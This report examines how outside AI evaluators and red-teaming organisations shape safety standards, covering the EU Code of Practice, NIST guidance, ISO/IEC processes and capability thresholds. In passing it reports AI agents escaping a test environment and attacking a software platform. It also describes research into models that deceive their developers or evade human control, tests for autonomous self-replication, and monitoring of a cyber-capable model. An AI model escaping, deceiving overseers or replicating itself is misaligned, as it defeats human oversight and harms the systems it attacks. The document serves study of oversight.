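# How third-party evaluators and red-teaming organisations shape the content of AI safety standards

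## AI safety standards and the outside organisations that test AI systems

An AI safety standard is a written, reusable statement of what the developer or tester of an AI system must or should do for safety. The term covers documents with very different levels of authority, from a company's published policy on its own models to a text that an international standards body adopts by consensus. Most of the documents discussed here concern frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art.

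Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test AI systems or examine the developer's safety practices. They measure how well a model can hack or answer questions about dangerous biology, look for signs of deception, and review the risk reports that companies write about themselves. Some also write test protocols and advise regulators, so some of what they learn from testing ends up in the rules.

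Demand for outside evaluators rose in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from the non-profit METR nearly the same access as an employee, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All of these steps are voluntary, so what evaluators look for and what counts as a bad result depend heavily on documents that are not legally binding.

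### The documents, from the loosest to the most binding

Evaluators' own protocols bind only those who adopt them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has one called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, helped to write AEF-1 and adds practices of its own, such as keeping a reserve of test tasks that it shares with nobody. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at METR and SecureBio, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

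A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its most capable models and responding to severe risks. The developer writes the plan and can rewrite it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, describes a typical process in which an internal team assesses what the model can do and then assesses the mitigations, and outsiders may support either stage.

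Government technical guidance carries more authority, though there is usually no penalty for ignoring it. In the United States, much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in 2024 with ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, has also issued a best-practice document. The UK AI Security Institute describes the network's best practices as support for third-party evaluators.

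A formal standard is a document that a recognised body such as ISO/IEC adopts under its consensus procedure. Nobody has to follow it until a law, a contract or a regulator refers to it. Formal standards can be very general. For example, the AI Standards Hub lists an ISO/IEC technical specification on AI system quality that contains no exact metrics or thresholds, on the grounds that these vary from system to system.

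The EU Code of Practice is more closely tied to law. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the final text in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives providers of general-purpose AI a way to comply with binding duties under the EU AI Act. According to the Commission, its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

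Statutes bind developers whether or not they agree, but they need not contain much about testing itself. The AI Act, the most important example here, sets the obligations and leaves the operational detail to the Code.

Texts at different levels borrow from one another in something like a circle. METR prototyped a scheme in which a developer plans its safeguards according to the measured capabilities of its models, and reports that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. The first commitment of the EU Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to adopt a framework of the same general shape, with tiers of risk and mitigations for each tier. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, asked NIST to add an appendix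 on advanced models to its draft testing standard, and pointed to its own reports on frontier frameworks as a record of the relevant practices. NIST intends that draft as raw material for ISO/IEC, and a recital in the EU Code says signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground.

So a practice that began inside a few companies could become an accepted way for them to comply with European law. The weakest step in this process is the one through NIST, which planned a high-level draft without prescriptive recommendations on methods and expects no more influence over the final ISO/IEC text than an ordinary contributor.

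### Four parts of a standard's content

A safety standard has to specify which risks it covers, where its thresholds lie, how to run the tests, and who does the checking, whether or not it is legally binding. Many documents specify only one or two of these.

The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. The EU Code is much broader and requires a provider to start by "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model". A narrow scope makes results easier to compare, but it also allows a developer to satisfy the standard in full without anyone examining other risks, such as cyberattacks.

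The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so brings its provider under the rules, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Code leaves providers to define and justify their own risk tiers for the models covered by the rules.

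The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone who writes an evaluation to supply evidence that a frontier model or a human can complete at least one sample of it. Without that check, a broken task that nobody could solve would look like proof that the model lacks the skill. METR (2024) makes a related recommendation about elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. It says testers should give the model the best available tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act), including at least the command line and room to reason step by step. METR presented these recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment, but more official texts tend to omit this caveat when they adopt such clauses.

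Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The first draft, as quoted by The Decoder, included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. The AI Act itself does not oblige developers to hire outside evaluators, as NPR reports, because the requirement is in the Code, which binds only those who sign it.

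### Evaluation, red teaming, verification and audit

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people often use auditing, red teaming, evaluation and assurance as synonyms, so organisations commission one activity and expect the results of another. Brundage and colleagues offer definitions that distinguish most of these terms.

Evaluation is a broad term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In the most common form, testers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and score what it does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which runs a working group on biological evaluations, stresses that a result describes one specified system under one specified procedure (NTI, 2026). The system includes the model and the instructions, tools and safeguards around it. Changing any of these may change the score, so a rule that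 refers only to "the model's score" leaves much undefined.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Bogen distinguishes two aims that call for different testers. To discover unforeseen harms, an organisation needs a broad group of people who are free to choose what they try. To test whether a particular safeguard works, it may do better with specialists who know exactly what they want to extract, and perhaps a fixed protocol for counting successes. If a standard requires "red teaming" without specifying an aim, either approach would satisfy it.

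Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. The standard can be the company's own policy, the law or industry best practice, and the choice affects how much the audit tells the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company might claim only that it thought about safety before release. An auditor could easily verify that claim, but doing so would tell the public almost nothing.

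If a developer announced that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, evaluators would measure the model's knowledge of the relevant biology, preferably with its safeguards off. A red team would try to get past the safeguards. Verification might involve checking that the version tested was the one customers received. An auditor would ask whether the developer ran all the tests in its own framework and acted on the results.

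Buck Shlegeris, of the non-profit Redwood Research, divides the field differently, into generating facts and analysing evidence. Dangerous-capability tests by METR or the UK institute produce new facts, whereas METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk weighed evidence that others had produced. He thinks the skills are so different that one organisation need not have both, and he criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for treating the two tasks as one. Brundage and colleagues include both in their definition of an audit because they think outsiders who cannot run their own tests must take too much of the company's information on trust. Shlegeris seems right about the skills, but the argument for joining the tasks is also strong. A standard should therefore state which task the outsider is to perform, because "external evaluation" can mean a fresh measurement or an opinion on the developer's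 measurements.

### The main organisations

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for government-recognised private verifiers, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It became known for measuring what agents can do on a computer, and now also investigates incidents and advises the European AI Office. Apollo Research, a London start-up, focuses on deception and scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, under which a team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

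SecureBio tests what AI models can do in biology and how well their safeguards against misuse work. Transluce, a research non-profit whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether models behave as people intend. Redwood Research works on the risk of humans losing control of AI and has reviewed safety analyses by OpenAI.

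The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, some before release. It publishes methods and findings on its open-source platform, Inspect, but cannot impose decisions on companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, used to be the US AI Safety Institute.

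Commercial testers include Scale AI, whose main business is training data, and Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. The company Goodfire studies how models work internally and will do so inside OpenAI.

### Who counts as a third party

The simplest definition of a third party is any organisation that the developer neither owns nor runs. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter standard for independence, which would also exclude an evaluator that has other significant business with the developer or accepts rewards that depend on its findings. Some real evaluators meet the simple definition but have difficulty meeting the stricter standard.

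Government institutes are outside the companies whose AI systems they test, and Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK and US institutes as evidence that outside assessment works. CEPA reports that before the release of GPT-5, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed in time. However, these institutes also write testing guidance, so they are not independent of the standard.

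In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first third-party evaluator with authority to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported in *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would jointly develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could volunteer a model, have Scale test it once and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world. Scale AI said the institute would use evaluation data to inform standards and policies, which gave a commercial tester a direct way to influence the rules. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. It is a third party to any developer that does not own it, but where the developer is a significant customer, the arrangement would fail the Forum's condition on other business. Because sharing was optional, a developer could also withhold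 a poor result from the institute, even though Scale had tested the model on the institute's behalf.

The same difficulty is more acute with Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Accenture as an embedded evaluator, which works inside the developer. Another part of Anthropic already had a partnership with Accenture to promote its products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic's criteria are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy of Accenture's size could meet those criteria but not the Forum's, because it can do a lot of business with a client without depending on it. Payment for the test itself is a separate issue. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no payment from others.

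A developer's own red team is not a third party, however good it is. Bogen places self-assessment at the low end of her scale of independence, but grants that privileged access can make it thorough. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, objected that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

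An evaluator can work inside an AI company and still be a third party. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and much the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. They remain a third party because METR employs them and Anthropic has given up any veto over their findings on risk, although it can still require narrow redactions.

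## How evaluators' work gets into a standard

### What counts as influence

An evaluator has influenced a standard if the text would have been different without the evaluator's work. Direct proof of this is rare because the alternative text doesn't exist for comparison. Most claims of influence in this field are based on a later standard containing something an evaluator recommended.

A match between a standard and an evaluator's recommendation is weak evidence that the evaluator influenced the standard, because many people recommend the same things. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews responses to a NIST request for information, in which the same proposals recur. They include least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs), runtime monitoring with a way to undo the agent's actions, and standardised evaluation.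 If NIST adopts any of these, no single filer could reasonably claim credit for it.

The test is also flawed in such cases. If ten organisations ask for the same clause and any one request would have been enough, the clause would have survived without any one of them, so by the definition none of them had influence. That is plainly wrong for the ten as a group. It is better to ask whether the text would have been different if no evaluator had asked for the clause. This may show that evaluators had influence as a group, even if each one's influence remains unknown.

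Standards also influence evaluators. When Apollo Research answered a NIST request for information in early 2024, it described its specialism as evasion of human control "through deception or obfuscation", which is close to the wording of the executive order behind the request. Its footnotes matched parts of the letter to NIST's questions. Evaluators have good reason to use a regulator's terms if they want to be heard, but any later resemblance between their letters and the regulator's text then comes partly from the regulator.

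Some evidence that an evaluator influenced a standard is stronger than a resemblance between their texts. The evaluator's work must have come first, and there must have been some way for it to reach the drafters. Much then depends on how distinctive the shared material is, since an odd phrase or unusual number that appears in one submission and then in the standard is unlikely to be a coincidence. A citation also helps, as does a change between two drafts that only one party requested. The best evidence would be a drafter's own account of where a clause came from, but drafters seldom give one.

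### Published methods and advice to developers

Evaluators can publish their methods without an invitation from a standards body. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) found few common frameworks that let one institution run another's AI evaluations. It named three, all made by evaluators: METR's Task Standard, a format for writing test tasks; Vivaria, METR's platform for running them; and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Because so few of these tools exist, anyone who writes guidance on testing is likely to refer to the same ones.

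The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft of voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), cites Vivaria, Inspect and METR's guidelines on elicitation in its endnotes. (A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health.) It also cites METR's work on how much a model can improve after training, in support of its advice that developers leave a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release.

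These citations show that the drafters knew METR's work and thought it worth passing on, but not quite that their advice would have been different without it. The institute tells developers to get a model's best performance by adjusting prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, much as METR does. But the same endnotes include a Google project on testing hacking skills and academic work on improving models cheaply after training, and the institute could probably have written the same recommendation from those.

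An evaluator can also help a developer to write its framework. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, an organisation that advises governments and companies on risk management. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says that SaferAI co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Co-writing a framework gives an outsider about as much influence as it can have, though the claim here is SaferAI's own. But a company framework covers only one company, which can change it at will. According to Campos, Anthropic dropped insider threats from one of its security commitments ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. METR's early work with developers on responsible scaling policies spread much further.

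### Findings and incidents

A finding that existing rules failed can force a revision. In August 2026 METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, describing how OpenAI's agents had behaved and worked together during the attack. That same month, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. This looks like the clearest case of an evaluator changing a standard.

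The dates make it harder to attribute OpenAI's rule change to METR's report. Axios was covering an announcement OpenAI made on 18 August, and METR did not publish until 26 August. OpenAI had also known since July that its own agents were probably responsible for the incident. METR may well have shared its findings before publishing them, but the incident alone gave OpenAI enough reason to change its rules.

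METR could still have influenced the content of the new rules. Showing this would require provisions in the revised text that address something METR discovered and OpenAI had missed. A general tightening of test environments would not be evidence of METR's influence, because any developer would do that after its agents had escaped from one.

NIST offers a second example of the same problem. After the incident, it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the launch to the renewed scrutiny of testing that followed the attack. But the programme will start with large vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, so it was probably not designed in response to agents breaking out of a test.

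### Evaluators who move into government

Some evaluators join a government body and help write the text. In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluations team. Nine months later the institute's draft of AI 800-1 cited both organisations. The draft took from the Alignment Research Center the "canary", a marker that evaluators place in test material so that developers can keep that material out of training data.

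The appointment may not explain the citations, because officials working on AI evaluation in 2024 would have known METR's guidelines anyway. A former evaluator probably has more effect on decisions that don't show up in citations, such as which problems the staff take up first. If so, appointing former evaluators may be an important route into standards, but it is also the hardest to test.

### How the EU Code was drafted

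Evaluators could contribute unusually directly to the drafting of the EU Code of Practice. Campos describes about ten months of intense work on the safety provisions, with nine expert chairs, three working groups and four drafts, including the final text. A further group dealt with transparency and copyright. Outsiders could register as participants, attend meetings and comment on each draft, but they had no vote. The chairs wrote the text and decided which comments to use.

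METR and RAND, a US research institute, took part, as did all the Western frontier developers. The developers also had more than ten workshops of their own with the drafters, so evaluators were competing for influence with companies that had more time to make their case.

Several of the chairs came from organisations that evaluate AI or study how to govern it. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK institute, and Alexander Zacherl was among its early staff. Markus Anderljung works at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. He also contributed to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the comments that Schuett, Williams and colleagues sent NIST on the first draft of AI 800-1. When the EU Code and a NIST document agree, the agreement may partly reflect the views of the same few people.

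Campos claims only a modest role for SaferAI. He says that it had published a framework combining AI developers' practices with established risk management, and that the Code has since largely improved on it. He does not claim to have written any of the Code's text. The Code follows the usual cycle of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them, which is roughly what SaferAI had proposed. But as Campos explains, aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry all arrived at much the same cycle, so the drafters could have taken it from any of them.

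It is also unclear whether the proposals of Paskov and colleagues, who wrote partly for the chairs of the working groups, influenced the Code. They wanted evaluations to have internal validity (the result is true of the test itself) and external validity (it also holds outside the test). Campos reports that the final Code contains details on both. But these are standard terms in the social sciences, so their appearance is poor evidence that the chairs took them from this paper.

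Comparing drafts can show that somebody had influence without showing who. According to Campos, protection for whistleblowers was in the first three drafts but not the fourth. He suspects that a large company pushed for the cut but says he is not sure. The most likely explanation is pressure from someone who disliked the clause. Evaluators and civil society groups that wanted to keep it evidently had less influence at that stage. There was also a separate dispute throughout the drafting over which risks the Code should list.

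Evaluators can still influence the Code now that its text is final, because some of its measures refer to the "state of the art". Campos expects the EU's AI Office to update what that phrase requires as methods improve. He guesses that the Office could start asking companies to use a good new method within 8 to 12 months. If he is right, evaluators can change what the Code requires without any change to its text. This would also strengthen the Code's influence on evaluators' work. Campos names risk modelling and risk estimation as areas where the Code will create demand, and SaferAI works on both.

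The AI Act also gives evaluators more formal ways to contribute. Paskov and colleagues point to the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, whose tasks include helping develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models, and to the Advisory Forum, which can set up sub-groups on particular questions. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### Votes and national bodies: ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

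It is much harder for evaluators to get their work into formal standards. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members, which have one vote each, are national standards bodies such as BSI for the UK and ANSI for the US, so an evaluator like METR or Apollo cannot join directly.

An ISO project begins as a proposal that members vote on. Experts in a working group then write drafts, and the committee comments on them until it is ready to send a text to all national bodies for a vote. Excluding abstentions, the text passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO's standard schedules allow 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication.

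An evaluator can join the committee that its national standards body runs to follow SC 42's work. That committee nominates experts to the working groups and decides how the country votes. The evaluator can also work through an organisation with liaison status, which may send experts and comments but cannot vote. Either way, the best time to influence a standard is early, when a few people are writing the first drafts. By the time of the main vote, an outsider who wants a substantial change has to persuade several countries.

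The slow pace of formal standards is a problem in a field where models change every few months. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, was already in draft when Apollo wrote to NIST in early 2024, but ISO didn't publish it until July 2025. The EU Code took less time to write from start to finish.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint AI committee is JTC 21. National bodies vote here too, with more weight for larger countries. Unlike its international counterpart, JTC 21 has a link to EU law, because the European Commission asked it for standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The committee missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

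Text can also move between the two systems. CEN and ISO have a cooperation treaty, the Vienna Agreement, and CEN has a permanent place on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, as Paskov and colleagues note. An evaluator that got a clause into an international standard could therefore see it appear later in a European one.

Apollo told NIST that JTC 21's standards would probably apply to advanced dual-use systems. The Commission's request turned out to concern high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, and the detailed rules for general-purpose models went into the Code. This helped evaluators, who could contribute to the Code directly, but it also means that few people have tested how much influence evaluators would have in JTC 21. Outsiders would struggle to judge that influence anyway, because the committees do not normally publish their working papers.

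### Requests, drafts and comments at NIST

NIST is the easiest of these bodies to approach. It typically publishes a request for information, then a draft, and, after a comment period, a revised draft or final text. Anyone can respond without a fee or a nomination. NIST also sometimes runs an open working group. It says that such a group, along with public feedback, informed its generative AI profile, in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*.

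Several comment periods in 2026 directly concerned evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on a draft about testing language models. In August NIST asked for views on a broader evaluation framework, and according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it particularly wanted to hear from organisations experienced in running AI evaluations.

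The testing standard that NIST is drafting for ISO/IEC is one of its "zero drafts", which evaluators can comment on without going through the difficult process of joining SC 42. NIST published an outline first and asked for comments by 12 September 2025. All submissions become public, and NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final product. For a similar draft on documentation, CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that organisations could hold their own listening sessions to collect comments.

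Public submissions and named acknowledgements would make influence much easier to trace, but the usual practice is to disclose less. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST thanks more than 70 experts for their comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 without naming them. It lists changes such as a new appendix on measurement and more attention to open models, but doesn't say who asked for them.

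The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes several changes as "aligned with" its earlier feedback. This more cautious wording is better because each organisation can compare its own submission with the result but cannot see how other comments influenced the drafters.

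The best-documented cause of a change at NIST is political. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists the tasks the agency has received, including one to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. This is better evidence of influence than exists for any evaluator's comment, because readers don't have to infer the cause from a resemblance between a request and the resulting text.

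### Apollo's requests and what NIST later wrote

Apollo's letter of early 2024 is worth examining closely because it contains many specific requests and NIST issued guidance on the same subject soon afterwards. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to produce guidelines on red-teaming AI models. NIST asked the public for information, and Apollo sent the letter in reply. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a first draft of the guidance, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

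The table compares Apollo's main requests with the second draft.

| What Apollo asked for | What the second draft contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A threat model before any test | Threat profiles before training, with the actor, the tasks and the harm | Yes |
| Tests of the whole system, with the tools it could realistically have | Tests during and after training and in downstream products, with strong elicitation | Mostly |
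| Minimum rules for reporting evaluations | Suggested documentation for each practice | Mostly |
| Access that depends on the kind of test | Access that depends on what an attacker might have | Partly |
| Independent red teams whose methods developers cannot see | Independence as one factor in choosing a team | Partly |
| Standard definitions of evaluation, red teaming and benchmarking | A definition of red teaming only | Mostly no |
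| A government agency to collect near misses | Advice to share misuse reports with incident databases and other developers | Mostly no |
| Accreditation of evaluators | No such scheme | No |
| Attention to deception and loss of human control | Guidance on deliberate misuse by people | No |

Some of the partial matches hide real differences. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to fine-tune a model and to see versions without guardrails, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. The institute also suggests testing a model without its safeguards, but it reasons from the attacker's position and says the red team should find the minimum access someone would need to cause the harm. This reasoning would not justify giving an evaluator more access than an outside attacker would have, though an evaluator looking for deception may need far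 more.

Apollo and the institute also differ on secrecy. Apollo argued that red-teaming works only if developers do not know the methods, since otherwise they may tune the model to pass. The institute asks for a description of each capability evaluation detailed enough to reproduce it, and has no rule that would keep a red team's methods from the developer. Both approaches are defensible. Apollo acknowledged the conflict between openness and preventing gaming, and asked NIST for guidance on it.

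The institute's glossary takes its definition of red teaming from the executive order, which describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. Apollo had proposed defining it more narrowly, as a search that shows a capability exists without establishing how often it would appear.

The largest gap concerns Apollo's own field. The institute's definition of a dual-use model, also from the executive order, includes a model that could evade human control through deception. But the guidelines cover only deliberate misuse and leave out accidental harms, so they don't say how to test for a model that deceives its overseers unless a person is misusing it. The title had already limited the subject to misuse, and probably no comment on testing methods could have changed that.

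Apollo's requests on international standards appear to have done better. It wanted NIST to lead work on global standards and share information with other countries. In July 2024 NIST issued a plan for global engagement that ANSI's *New NIST Guidance Focuses on Global Engagement for AI Standards* (2024) describes in very similar terms. But ANSI also reports that the plan's priorities came from an earlier NIST plan for federal engagement in AI standards, so Apollo's letter can at most have encouraged an idea NIST already had.

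The comparison shows that Apollo wrote first, that it had a way to reach NIST and that some of its requests resemble the later text, but not that the text would have been different without Apollo. Threat modelling was already standard practice in computer security, and many others were writing to NIST, including GovAI, which had answered the same request for information. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) made a similar request to Apollo's on incident reporting a few months before the second draft. Apollo also commented on NIST's draft profile on generative AI, but there NIST lists it among many commenters, including Amazon and the American Bankers Association.

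NIST's draft contains the requests that many people would have made, such as threat models and better documentation. The requests more particular to Apollo, such as its definitions and a national collector of near misses, are missing or much weaker. This pattern is what one would expect if Apollo's letter had made little difference. It is not conclusive, because voluntary guidelines are a poor place to set up an accreditation scheme or give an agency new duties, however persuasive the letter was. The letter may also have had some influence after the draft. Apollo had suggested keeping benchmarks away from developers, and NIST's blind-test programme of 2026 does something similar.

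The guidelines had an uncertain future. President Trump revoked the executive order within a week of the second draft, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page, last updated that month, still listed the document as a draft open for comment. Developers did not have to follow the guidelines, even if evaluators' work could be shown to have shaped them.

The best evidence that Apollo reached the drafters is in an endnote. The institute advises developers to make a red team's task easier, for example with extra access to the model, if the team has fewer resources than a real attacker. The endnote cites a 2024 paper arguing that black-box access, which shows only a model's inputs and outputs, is insufficient for rigorous audits. Three of that paper's many authors, Jérémy Scheurer, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, worked at Apollo, and Apollo had recommended the paper to NIST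 in a footnote to its letter. NIST's staff could easily have found such a prominent paper on their own. Still, this is the only recommendation visibly supported by work from Apollo's staff, and that work reached NIST as published research, whether or not anyone there read the letter.

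## Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework or rule requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards. The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and, if the model has it, may not continue without better protection. This idea has spread further than anything else evaluators have contributed to safety standards. It also makes their work necessary, because nobody can apply such a rule without a test.

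### The five parts of a threshold rule

A complete capability-threshold rule has a threat model, an ability, a threshold, a test and a required response. OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks has all five, and the company had to apply it to its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, and how. In the most common threat model for cyber risk, attackers use an AI model to automate or improve attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's highest capability level, Critical, is for abilities that would create a new route to severe harm with no real precedent.

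The ability is what the model must be able to do for the threat to become real. In this case, that means finding zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, and writing code that exploits them.

A capability threshold sets how much of an ability is too much. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many important, well-defended real systems with no human involved. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

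OpenAI tested Astra by running internal evaluations over several days and consulting experts. The results did not show that Astra had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High capability threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it requires them during development, even if no release is planned. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff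 should stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI started this response 25 days before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. Another company with the same threshold could wait for proof before responding. Rules therefore need to specify what developers must do while the evidence is unclear, but many do not.

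### From a replication test to company policies

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave METR, then called ARC Evals, access to the model. The team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The GPT-4 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reported that it was "ineffective" at this. But the team tested an earlier version than the one the public received, and could not fine-tune it.

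Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told TIME that METR started with autonomy because it takes less specialised expertise to test than biological risk, and because people could not simply switch off an AI that acted fully independently.

In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included testing whether models could "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The wording is close to what ARC Evals had tested for, although self-replicating machines are an old worry and others could have suggested it. The commitments set no threshold and required no response to the results.

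METR supplied those missing parts with the responsible scaling policy, a concept it introduced in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It set a threshold for autonomous replication that, if crossed, would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A later version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

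In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its autonomous replication threshold to a "checkpoint", and reaching it would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had first chosen this ability partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. Companies still use capability thresholds, but METR now lists autonomous replication, the ability evaluators first tested, among those that only some companies' policies cover.

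### The Seoul commitments and METR's comparison

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. This extended the central promise of Anthropic's policy to 20 companies. But the commitments did not name any specific capabilities, and companies could base their thresholds on estimates of risk or other factors rather than on capabilities.

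Twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

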